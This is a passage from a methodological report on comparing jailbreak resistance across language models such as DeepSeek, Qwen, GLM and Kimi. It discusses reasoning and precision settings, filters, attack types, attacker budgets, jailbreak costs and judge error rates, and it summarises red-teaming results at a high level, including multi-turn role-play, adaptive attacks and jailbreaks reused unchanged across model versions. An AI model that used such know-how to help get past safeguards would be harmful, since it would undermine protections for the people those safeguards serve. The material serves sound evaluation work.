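Reasoning raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every row. With reasoning off for both models, the larger one resists every attack better than the smaller one, or almost as well. If a tester leaves reasoning on for the larger model and off for the smaller one, the larger model does worse on three of the four attacks.

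There are some reasons for caution. Yang's instructions to the judge include an example in which the reasoning forms part of the answer, so some of the extra successes may be harmful material in the reasoning, which a product can hide from its users. The genetic algorithm's rates are also the same, to within 0.1 points, on a second collection of different requests, so one set may be a copying error. The pattern also has exceptions, such as Alibaba's hosted qwen-plus, where reasoning cut the success rate of the genetic algorithm's prompts from 38.3% to 29.2%.

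Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, reached the opposite conclusion, with an average ASR of 42.5% for reasoning models and 45.5% for non-reasoning models. However, they compared different checkpoints, so other changes in training may account for the difference. Yang's results for Qwen3 are better evidence about the effect of the reasoning setting. His DeepSeek comparison has the same weakness as theirs, because it compares V3-0324 without reasoning to R1-0528 with reasoning.

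Krishna and colleagues' results show how the choice of models can affect a ranking. Among the models without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 (39.1%) and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct (38.8%) were nearly level. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (34.9%) led Qwen's QwQ-32B (39.1%) by about 4 points.

The averages also hide large differences between attacks. Jailbreaks from an automated search succeeded in 3.7% of attempts on V3 and 81.5% on R1, while requests for malicious web code succeeded in 37.2% of attempts on V3 and none on R1. The automated search rates are consistent with 27 attempts per model, with one success on V3 and 22 on R1, so the difference is large but rests on few trials. It is also unclear which version of V3 was tested, because the paper dates the model to December 2024 but links to V3-0324, released in March 2025.

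### Numerical precision

Developers usually release a model's parameters as 16-bit numbers. Rounding them to 8 or 4 bits, known as *quantization*, saves memory and lets the model run on cheaper hardware. An operator can also quantize the cache that stores the model's calculations on the conversation so far.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured how rounding the cache affects the refusal rate on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests, sent without jailbreaks. A higher rate is better here.

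| Precision of the cache | DeepSeek-7B refuses | Llama-3.1-8B refuses |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16 bits | 93.8% | 93.1% |
| 8 bits | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| 4 bits | 91.9% | 94.4% |
| 3 bits | 47.7% | 96.3% |
| 2 bits | 14.4% | 40.6% |

DeepSeek-7B is slightly ahead at 16 and 8 bits, slightly behind at 4 and nearly 50 points behind at 3. Few businesses would choose a setting as extreme as 3 bits, but the table shows that giving every model the same precision does not guarantee a fair comparison, because rounding damages some models much sooner than others.

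Rounding the weights had smaller and less regular effects in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026). On 200 jailbreak prompts, a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B differed from the 16-bit version by 10 percentage points, but the difference shrank on 400 new prompts, so testing only the first 200 would have overstated it.

The 4-bit version also refused fewer harmless prompts in one collection (12.4% instead of 21.0%), but the rate barely changed on another collection. The choice of prompts can therefore affect whether a rounded model looks stricter or laxer.

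### Prompts, templates and sampling

A system prompt can make a model stricter without changing its weights. Yang tested something similar by adding a request for a safe answer to each attack prompt. With reasoning on, the ASR of the genetic algorithm's prompts fell from 40.2% to 21.5% on Qwen3-8B and from 70.8% to 33.5% on Qwen3-4B. He put the request in the user's message, so it might work better or worse in a system prompt. Still, if one model in a comparison has a default system prompt that mentions safety and another has none, part of the gap between them may come from a sentence that any business could add or delete.

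Before a conversation reaches the model, software also wraps it in a *chat template*, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The model learned to refuse in conversations with this format, and may behave differently if a tester uses the wrong one. Even with the right template, a model can fail to follow the format. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* found that Qwen2.5-3B, when quantized to one 4-bit format, failed to end its turn in 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts and went on to write an invented message from the user. A judge could then score the model's answer to that invented message.

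Temperature is a sampling setting. At 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, so repeating a prompt normally gives the same answer. Suppose the bookshop's assistant gives away a certain ending 30% of the time at the developer's recommended temperature. A tester who asks once at temperature 0 will probably see a refusal and record no weakness, but a customer who asks three times at the recommended temperature has a 66% chance of getting the ending ($1 - 0.7^3$).

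Deniz and colleagues ran nearly all their tests once, at temperature 0, and limited each answer to 2,048 tokens. Such a limit can also affect a reasoning model's attack success rate (ASR), because the model may run out of tokens before it reaches its answer. Yang found that harmful answers tended to follow longer reasoning, so a tight limit might cut off the very answers that would have counted as successes.

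### Where the model runs

A tester can use the developer's service, use another company that hosts the model, or download the weights and run them. The first two are quick and need no expensive hardware, but they leave the tester dependent on the provider's choices.

One choice is which checkpoint to serve. When Yang ran his tests, "deepseek-chat" on DeepSeek's service pointed to V3-0324 and "deepseek-reasoner" to R1-0528. For Alibaba's model he used "qwen-plus-latest", which is designed to point to the newest version. Someone who repeats the test a year later with the same names may be testing different models. Deniz and colleagues recorded the identifiers they used and the date they last tested each model, because a host can change the weights without telling anyone.

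The host also decides whether to add filters, which can affect the results more than any other setting, as Azure's did when PointGuard AI tried jailbreaks on DeepSeek-R1.

Downloading the weights gives the tester control over which version of the model is tested and how it is run. It also matches what a business gets if it hosts the model itself, though not what a customer of the developer's app gets.

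### How CAISI ran GLM-5.2

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is a good example of disclosure. CAISI names the graphics processors it rented and cites an OpenRouter listing as its reason for running the downloaded weights at 8-bit precision. It followed Z.ai's recommendations for the system prompt, temperature, context length and maximum output, and set reasoning to its highest level.

CAISI then checked the set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two tests of ability, GPQA-Diamond in science and AIME 2026 in mathematics. A broken template or the wrong settings would probably have lowered its scores. This check can catch even small differences in set-up. On three other mathematics tests, CAISI's scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt supplied by Z.ai, which only tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence.

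Matching scores in science and mathematics do not prove that 8-bit precision left the model's refusals intact. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding made a model fulfil more unsafe requests even though it could still follow most ordinary instructions, and that refusal and instruction-following declined independently. Rounding to 8 bits is much milder, so it probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's refusals. CAISI could have tested this by sending the model some harmful requests at both precisions. Z.ai had published no security results for CAISI to check against.

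#### Filters on one side only

In its tests of security and safeguards, CAISI ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards on, including any classifiers for particular subjects, because the public gets the models that way. It added no such safeguards to the Chinese open-weight models, because a business that hosts one itself gets only the weights.

This comparison is fair for a business deciding between a closed service and an unprotected download, but it does not fairly test which developer trained its model better, because the closed models have two layers of defence and the open ones have one. If the closed model's filters were as effective as Azure's were on R1, two models with equally resistant weights could differ by 30 points. The business could also add its own filters to the open model, but CAISI's report does not estimate how well that would work.

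The imbalance does not affect the ranking among the Chinese models, since all of them ran without added filters. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 may resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking better than the other Chinese models is therefore more reliable than any comparison with the American models.

The same American model can also appear in two configurations in the report. For the tests of ability, CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards disabled, as in its joint tests with UK AISI. A reader who combines the ability and security scores of "GPT-5.5" is therefore describing a product the public can't use.

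### When the newest model is not open

Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without its weights. The best Qwen model is now different from the best one that anyone can download. Alibaba had also kept an earlier leading model, Qwen2.5-Max, closed, so readers of older comparisons also need to check whether the weights of the Qwen model tested were available.

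Comparing Alibaba's new flagship Qwen model with a downloaded DeepSeek model may give Qwen the benefit of Alibaba's filters. Testing the best open Qwen model instead is fairer but leaves out Alibaba's strongest model. Either choice can be reasonable if the publisher says which one it made.

Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Ding and Anderson, these moves followed a Chinese government proposal to ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The proposal could also limit the use of "world-leading" models abroad.

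These changes can lower an ASR without making a model more likely to refuse. If a tester asks for malicious code and the judge counts only code that works, a model that tries to help but lacks the skill gets the same score as one that refuses. UK AISI and CAISI's July results for Kimi K3 may also be a poor guide to K3.1 Pro, despite the similar names.

### What a report must state

For every model in its table, a comparison should give:

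- the exact checkpoint and its release date, including whether it is a base, chat or specialised model and, if it is distilled, which model it started from;
- its size, and whether anyone can download the weights;
- whether reasoning was on, at what level, and how many tokens the model could use;
- the precision of the weights and of the cache;
- the full system prompt and the chat template;
- the temperature and other sampling settings;
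- who hosted the model, the identifier that the tester used and the dates of the tests;
- any filters on prompts or answers, or a plain statement that the tester could not find out;
- which of the developer's own results the tester reproduced in the same configuration.

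## Choosing the attacks and the attacker's budget

Even with the checkpoint and its configuration fixed, the attack success rate (ASR) can be near 0% or near 100%, depending on the attacks. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service and published the results in May 2026. The model refused every harmful request sent in plain form, but *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports three jailbreaks that succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every domain tested, from chemical and nuclear weapons to cyberattacks. One of the three had already been posted on social media as an attack on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro 100% of the time.

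Two months later, the same model scored 93.5 out of 100 for resistance to a set of well-known jailbreaks in Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud provider commissioned from Superagent.sh. The harmful requests and the judges differed too, so the attacks may not explain the whole gap. Still, a buyer who saw only one of these results would judge the model very differently from one who saw only the other.

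### Five kinds of test

| Type of test | What the tester sends | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Harmful requests with no disguise | Whether the model refuses when nobody tries to trick it |
| Fixed attack library | The same prewritten jailbreaks to every model | How well the model withstands those particular attacks |
| Best public attack for each model | Several known jailbreaks, of which only the most successful counts | What someone could achieve by searching the web and trying a few things |
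| Multi-turn conversation | A series of messages that leads up to the harmful request | Whether the model keeps refusing as a conversation develops |
| Adaptive attack | Messages that the attacker revises after seeing the model's replies | What a persistent attacker could achieve with a given amount of effort |

The five attack types overlap, since a conversation can follow a fixed script or adapt to the model's answers. None of them covers agent hijacking, which needs a separate test.

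### The same test or the same effort

A fixed library, such as Protect AI's, gives every model the same test, and anyone who has the library can repeat it. But the mix of attacks can determine which model does better, as in PointGuard AI's comparison of DeepSeek and Qwen.

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* compared DeepSeek with older GPT models, using seven attack methods and the 510 harmful behaviours in HarmBench, a standard public collection. DeepSeek partly resisted attacks optimised by a program but was more vulnerable to prompts written by hand. A library made up mostly of computer-generated attacks would therefore make DeepSeek look more secure than a library of handwritten ones would.

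Developers can also train a model to refuse the prompts in a public library, which improves its score even if a new attack would work as well as before. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected developers to have patched widely shared jailbreaks, so for *AI Security Leaderboard* they rewrote public techniques instead of copying the prompts. But DeepSeek evidently hadn't patched the V3.2 jailbreak that FAR.AI reused on V4-Pro. If one developer patches public attacks and another doesn't, scores from a public library may mostly reflect that difference. A private library avoids this problem, but outsiders can't check whether its prompts work better against one model because they happen to suit it.

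The results also depend on the skill of whoever assembles the attack library. Timm and colleagues built 1,000 jailbreaks by combining 67 basic techniques at random, and an experienced tester built another 500 from the same techniques. They counted a jailbreak as "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain. Of the random jailbreaks, 6.3% were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 1.8% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the tester's jailbreaks, 77% were universal against Grok and 46% against Gemini. Grok did worse on both sets, but the gap between the models was 4.5 percentage points with the random jailbreaks and 31 with the tester's.

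A tester can avoid some of these problems by reporting the most successful attack on each model. This is fair only if every model faces the same list of candidate attacks, because a model that faces twenty has more chances to do badly than one that faces five. The tester also has to measure the chosen attack on new requests. Timm and colleagues first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least four. A jailbreak that works on only 30% of requests would pass this test by luck about one time in five. They therefore retested the remaining jailbreaks on 24 different requests, and tested those that passed this second round on all 72 requests in the domain.

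#### Adaptive attacks

Training a model to refuse a particular list of prompts helps much less against an adaptive attacker, who looks for each model's own weaknesses. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Nasr and colleagues on 12 defences for language models. Fixed attacks often had success rates near 0% against these defences, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

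But the models no longer face the same test, so the tester has to put the same amount of effort into attacking each one. In the second part of Ubicloud's study, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 attacked every model, trying about 12 attack ideas in each area. The scores below are for jailbreaks alone, and higher is better.

| Model | Public jailbreaks | Adaptive jailbreaks | Ideas that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
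| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 1 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0 | 58.3 | 5 of 12 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 99.5 | 83.3 | 2 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.5 | 25.0 | 9 of 12 |

Kimi beats DeepSeek in both columns. Nvidia's Nemotron goes from half a point behind Kimi to 25 points ahead, but that lead is based on three attack ideas. According to the study, readers should treat the adaptive scores as a sign of direction, not a precise ranking.

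Adaptation doesn't account for the whole drop. In the adaptive part, a model also failed if its reasoning contained forbidden material, even if it refused in its final answer. The public jailbreak test had graded only the final answer. The attacker also started from each model's weakest results in the earlier tests.

"The same effort" can mean equal time, equal spending or equal numbers of attempts, and each favours a different kind of model. A model that reasons slowly before answering faces fewer attempts in a fixed number of hours, and a cheap model faces more attempts for a fixed sum. Giving every model the same number of attempts avoids both problems, but a real attacker can afford more attempts on the cheap model. The attacker's ability matters too, since a stronger attacking model would probably find more weaknesses, and the increase might differ between targets.

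### One prompt or a whole conversation

Chang and colleagues at the networking company Cisco tested eight open-weight models, three of them Chinese, in two ways. First they sent each model 1,024 single prompts, drawn at random from a private database. Then they had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, hold conversations with each model and adapt its messages to the replies. It pursued 96 harmful goals with five strategies, and the conversations averaged five to ten turns.

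| Model | ASR, single prompts | ASR, conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |

GLM ranks first in both single-prompt and conversational attacks. Qwen beats DeepSeek by about 5 points on single prompts but trails it by about 6.5 points in conversations, so the ranking of those two depends on which type of attack is used.

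Qwen did worse than DeepSeek against four of the five conversation strategies. The gap was widest for role-play, at 84.3% for Qwen and 71.5% for DeepSeek. When the attacker responded to refusals by reframing the request, DeepSeek did slightly worse, at 82.4% to Qwen's 81.8%.

The number of conversations behind the swap is unclear. Chang and colleagues give a total of 499 "across all models", which would be about 62 per model. But 96 goals and five strategies make 480 combinations, so 499 may be the number per model. The gap between Qwen and DeepSeek is about four conversations if 499 is the total, and about 33 if it is the number per model.

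They suggest that Qwen's large rise comes from Alibaba's focus on capability, and note that its technical report didn't discuss safety. But they say the same about DeepSeek's report, so this doesn't explain why Qwen fell behind DeepSeek. They also credit Google's emphasis on safety for Gemma-3-1B's result, which was fifth on single prompts and first in conversations. That may be right, but Gemma is by far the smallest of the eight models, and it may just have failed to follow some conversations.

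#### Combining the two results

Cisco now runs a public leaderboard that combines both kinds of test. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that resistance to single prompts and resistance in conversations each count for half of a model's score. The leaderboard includes models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax.

This formula gives GLM-4.5-Air 72.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 51.1 and Qwen3-32B 50.6 on the 2025 results. DeepSeek narrowly beats Qwen, but Qwen would win by 0.6 points if single prompts counted for 60% instead of 50%. These are not the leaderboard's own scores, which may come from newer tests, but readers should look at the two halves separately when two models are close together on the leaderboard.

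Conversations don't always make a model easier to attack. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with both single prompts and conversations. The attack success rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.1% on single prompts to 73.4% in conversations, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell by almost 35 points. A tester therefore can't estimate one rate by adding a fixed amount to the other.

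Cisco's two tests differ in more than length, since the conversations are also adaptive and have their own list of goals. *MultiBreak* (2026) isolates the effect of length better because it uses the same harmful goals for single prompts and conversations. Conversations succeeded more often than single prompts, and longer conversations succeeded more often than shorter ones. In the five categories where single prompts were least successful, six-turn conversations raised the ASR by up to 44.8%.

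### When every model fails, or none does

In January 2025, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek-R1 with 50 HarmBench prompts and recorded an attack success rate of 100%. The result showed a serious problem with R1, but a score of 100% is of little use for ranking models. If another model also fails all 50, the test can't show which is worse, even if one fails at the first attempt and the other only after many. FAR.AI's three attacks on V4-Pro have the same limitation, called a *ceiling effect*, because no model could do more than two points worse.

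Plain requests often produce the opposite problem, a *floor effect*. In Tong and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the three Qwen models scored almost the same on plain requests and differed clearly only when the testers added jailbreaks.

A ceiling can also affect part of a test without being visible in the total score. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) describes multi-turn attacks on ten large models using 100 harmful requests. Nineteen requests succeeded against all ten models, so they raised every score equally and did not affect the ranking. Another 60 succeeded against eight or nine models. The ranking therefore depended on the remaining 21 requests and on which one or two models resisted each of the 60. Some models' results also varied widely by type of request. MiniMax M2's attack success rate, for example, was 10% on violence and 70% on privacy.

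A fixed library can still separate models if its attacks are neither too weak nor too strong. In July 2026 the security company F5 tested models with common jailbreaks and prompt injections and gave higher scores to those that resisted more. Qwen3.5-397B scored 81.13, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 scored 73.80 and GLM-5.2 scored 46.58. These scores are far enough apart to at least rank the models, though another library might rank them differently.

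A leaderboard that lists dozens of models at exactly 100% is suspect. The attacks may have been too strong to separate the models, or the site may have filled in a default value for models that nobody tested. Readers can check whether the number of models the publisher claims to have tested matches the number in the table.

### How many tries the attacker gets

A tester can move a result towards the ceiling or away from it by changing the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

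$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that every try fails. Suppose one model gives in to 2% of tries and another to 5%.

| Tries | Model at 2% per try | Model at 5% per try | Gap in points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 3 |
| 5 | 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 25 | 40% | 72% | 33 |
| 100 | 87% | 99% | 13 |
| 200 | 98% | nearly 100% | 2 |

The models are the same in every row, but a publisher who allows one try could describe both as secure. With 25 tries, the publisher could report a wide gap between them, and with 200, that both had failed. The gap is widest at about 30 tries. None of these budgets is wrong in itself, since a curious customer of the bookshop may try five times, while someone running a script can easily try 200.

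#### When the tries are not independent

The formula assumes, often wrongly, that a failed try has no bearing on whether the next one will succeed. At temperature 0, for instance, sending the same prompt 200 times normally amounts to one try. Two hundred rewordings of one idea may not be much better, because a model that detects the idea will refuse most of them.

This affects the models' ranking as well as their rates. Suppose the bookshop tests two assistants on 100 novels. Assistant A reveals any ending in 2% of tries, independently each time. Assistant B always reveals the same five endings and never the other 95. With one try per novel, A's expected ASR is 2% and B's is 5%, so A looks safer. With three tries, A's expected ASR rises to 5.9%, slightly higher than B's, which stays at 5%. With 25 tries, A is expected to reveal about 40 endings, while B still reveals five.

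A comparison with a single try per request can't distinguish these two kinds of weakness. The tester needs to repeat each request and report the ASR after, say, one, five and 25 tries. If the two models' ASR curves cross as the number of tries grows, neither model is safer at every budget.

#### Tries within a conversation

The formula can also help interpret Cisco's results for open-weight models, because each message in a conversation gives the attacker another chance. If each message succeeded independently at the single-prompt rate, the ASR for a ten-message conversation would be about 54% for GLM-4.5-Air, 74% for Qwen3-32B and 86% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The measured rates were 48%, 86% and 80%.

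This calculation is rough, because the early messages in a conversation are often harmless and the two tests had different goals. Still, much of the rise could come from the extra tries rather than from any special weakness in long conversations. Extra tries alone can't explain why Qwen and DeepSeek swapped ranks, because under the formula the model with the lower rate per try also has the lower overall rate, however many tries the attacker gets. Qwen may really be weaker in conversations, or the swap may be due to the goals, the judge or chance.

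### Measuring the attacker's cost

An attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show how much work it took to find a successful attack. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK* that evaluations often rely too much on such narrow measures. FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak.

Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who works through random combinations of known techniques. The attacker tries each combination on eight harmful requests and drops it unless it works on at least four. The combinations that pass go on to a longer test, of 103 requests in all, and the attacker stops at the first one that proves to be universal. The cost is roughly

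$$\text{price per attempt} \times \text{combinations tried} \times \text{attempts per combination}$$

Suppose one combination in 50 is universal, one in ten passes the first screen, and an attempt costs 10 cents. Each combination then takes 17.5 attempts on average: eight for the screen, plus a one-in-ten chance of another 95. Fifty combinations take 875 attempts and cost $87.50. Without the screen, the same search would take 5,150 attempts and cost $515. The full calculation also raises the cost when the successful jailbreaks are close variants of one another, because variants of one idea don't count as separate weaknesses.

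In the leaderboard's first edition, Timm and colleagues put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that if one exists, finding it with the same method would probably cost at least $14,200. They also tested three earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. All seven are closed American models, so the leaderboard doesn't help someone choose between Qwen and DeepSeek.

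Cost can separate models that would all score 100% if the attacker had enough tries, but it doesn't separate the two strongest models, which tie at "more than $14,200". The figures also leave out adaptive attacks, which can work best against well-defended models but which Timm and colleagues considered too expensive to run on this scale.

The dollar amounts depend heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, but a table in the technical report puts it at $206. The lower figure probably comes from dividing FAR.AI's total spending by the number of jailbreaks it found, while the higher one is for a hypothetical attacker who needs only one. The announcement also describes a $58 attack that worked in every domain, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak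 for Grok 4.5 in biology. The order of the models is more dependable than the amounts, since it stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions.

Price differences between Chinese open-weight models distort comparisons of the dollar cost of breaking them. If an attempt costs 1 cent on one model and 10 cents on another, the first will look ten times easier to break even when both resist equally well. The dollar figure is still useful for estimating what a real attacker would pay, but a comparison of the models should also give the number of attempts. An attacker who downloads the weights pays for hardware rather than a hosted service, so the hosted price may not apply.

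The attacker's budget can also be measured in time. Struppek and colleagues estimate that the public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 15 minutes of an attacker's effort, and the other two took 45 and 150 minutes. If the same testers needed two days to reach 100% on a Qwen model, the two models would have the same attack success rate, but a buyer would have good reason to prefer Qwen.

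## Scoring the answers and testing the difference

After running the attacks, the tester has to decide which of the hundreds or thousands of answers count as successes. People do this best, but they are slow and expensive, so most testers rely on an automatic judge. The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of attack. In one experiment, the attack success rate (ASR) was 6% with one judge model and 88% with another.

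### Kinds of judge

The oldest automatic method, *refusal matching*, looks for a stock refusal phrase at the start of an answer and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. It takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same answer, but it makes obvious mistakes. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked for an advertisement that would persuade children to eat laundry detergent, and instead warns parents to keep detergent away from children. Refusal matching counts this as a successful attack because the warning contains no stock phrase.

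This kind of mistake is a *false positive*. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared several judges with the majority view of three experts. One refusal-matching rule had a false-positive rate of 23%, meaning it counted 23% of failed attacks as successes.

A *trained classifier* is trained on answers that people have labelled. HarmBench's classifier takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the tested model's answer, then labels the answer as an example of that behaviour or not.

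Testers can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge the answers. Some ask for a single verdict, while others supply a *rubric*, a list of criteria to score one by one. StrongREJECT's rubric gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer on how specific and convincing it is. JADES splits each harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels, using the same underlying language model for the five that need one. On JailbreakQR, a collection of 400 answers, JADES matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT's rubric 89.5% and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. These three also ranked highest, in the same order, on another collection, JailMeter-Eva. The creators of JADES built JailbreakQR, which might favour JADES, but the creators of a rival judge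 built JailMeter-Eva.

Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. Only 73 of JailMeter-Eva's 330 answers are real successes, so a judge that called every attack a failure would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the answers it counted as successes were real successes. Mu's figures imply that the judge found about 55 of the 73 real successes and wrongly counted about 30 failures as successes, so it would report an ASR of 26% instead of 22%. Its errors partly cancelled out here, but they might not on another model's answers.

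The score also depends on which language model the judge uses. Davis and colleagues attacked Qwen2-7B-Instruct with computer-generated suffixes and scored the answers with three small judge models. The table gives the resulting attack success rates.

| Method of judging | Qwen 3.5 9B as judge | Ministral 3 8B as judge | Gemma 4 12B as judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A yes-or-no question | 6% | 10% | 88% |
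| StrongREJECT's rubric | 50% | 22% | 50% |
| Reconstructing the request | 48% | 36% | 42% |

Refusal matching gave 78%. Davis and colleagues invented the reconstruction method, in which a language model is given only the answer and reconstructs the request it would satisfy. The judge then checks whether this reconstruction matches the original request better than a set of similar decoys do. The method rarely counts a refusal as a success, but it misses many real successes when the answer contains too little to identify the request.

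The judge models also helped steer the attacks, so each column comes from a separate run, and some of the variation may come from differences in the attacks. Larger judge models might also agree more closely. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 requests per run. With that few requests, chance could easily move a rate by 10 points, but not by 82.

### Compliance, detail and accuracy

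Suppose a customer of the bookshop uses a jailbreak to ask who the murderer is, and it is the doctor. If the assistant agrees to reveal the ending and then says nothing about it, it has complied without giving any detail. If it explains at length how the gardener did it, the answer is detailed but wrong. Only an answer that names the doctor gives away the ending. A judge could reasonably count one, two or all three of these answers as successes, depending on what the shop wants to know.

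CAISI's safeguards tests of GLM-5.2 measured compliance and detail separately. One set contained 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, such as developing malicious code, sabotage and getting past common defences. Each request stated a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cyber tasks also have legitimate uses. CAISI sent the requests in plain form and then with a jailbreak, using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks was most effective on each model. Language models judged whether each answer complied fully. Each question also had its own list of relevant keywords, and CAISI measured detail as the share of those keywords that appeared in the answer.

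GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even with the best jailbreak. Jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker who used one to get past a refusal might learn less than from an answer to a plain request. The keyword measure is rough, since an answer can contain all the right terms and still be useless.

The low compliance rate applies only to openly malicious requests. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench that stated no malicious purpose, the model never refused, although each task could run to 300 messages. An attacker who does not state a malicious purpose may therefore need no jailbreak.

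CAISI also used a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models tested, but it answered more than the American models, and in more detail. Public jailbreaks often reduced the detail of these answers too. The test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so an answer full of mistakes could score as badly for safety as a correct one.

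Scoring can reasonably leave out accuracy when the aim is to test whether a model refuses, but estimating how much harm the answers could do requires an expert to check them or a practical test of whether they work.

#### When a weak model looks safe

A judge that counts only useful answers can make a less capable model look safe. Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful requests. Model A refuses 80 and gives useful answers to the other 20. Model B refuses 40 and answers 60, but only 15 of its answers are useful. Counting every answer as a successful attack gives A an attack success rate (ASR) of 20% and B a rate of 60%, so A looks much safer. Counting only useful answers leaves A at 20% but lowers B to 15%, which makes B look slightly safer.

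B's advantage comes entirely from its lack of knowledge. If its developer releases a more capable version with the same refusal training, up to 60 of its answers could become useful. A buyer who plans to upgrade therefore needs to see both rates. Testing each model on harmless questions of similar difficulty would also help show whether useless answers reflect caution or ignorance.

#### CAISI's earlier result for DeepSeek

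NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports the much-quoted finding that, once testers applied a well-known jailbreak, DeepSeek-R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests. The American reference models answered 8%. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models CAISI tested.

The 94% is a response rate, so it does not measure how useful the answers were. It also can't show how much safer GLM-5.2 is than R1-0528, because CAISI changed how it chose jailbreaks between the two evaluations. DeepSeek has since released newer models, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

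### How a judge's errors create a gap

Let $p$ be a model's true ASR, $s$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ its false-positive rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard relationship between the true rate and the one that the tester observes:

$$\text{observed ASR} = s \cdot p + f \cdot (1-p)$$

The first term covers real successes that the judge catches, and the second covers failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two models both have a true ASR of 20%, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes on each. The judge's false-positive rate is 5% on model A but 20% on model B, perhaps because B often discusses a topic at length before declining to help.

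- For A, the observed ASR is $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 22\%$.
- For B, the observed ASR is $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.20 \times 0.8 = 34\%$.

The two models are equally resistant, but the table shows a gap of 12 points. If A's true attack success rate (ASR) were 25%, its observed ASR would still be only about 26%, so A would rank as safer than the other model despite being more vulnerable. Adding more prompts would not correct this, because the judge would make the same kinds of errors on them.

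A tester who knows the error rates can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula from 1978, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which rearranges the equation above:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed ASR} - f}{s - f}$$

For model B, this gives $(0.34 - 0.20)/(0.90 - 0.20) = 20\%$, the true rate. To estimate $s$ and $f$, people have to label a sample of the answers, including some that the judge counted as failures. Uncertainty in those estimates adds to the uncertainty in the corrected rate.

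The tester needs to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying the same correction to both models can bias the comparison when the judge's errors differ between them. In the example, a tester who pooled the two models' answers might estimate a false-positive rate of 12.5% for both. The corrected rates would then be 12.3% for A and 27.7% for B, widening the false gap from 12 points to more than 15.

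#### Do judges' errors really differ between models?

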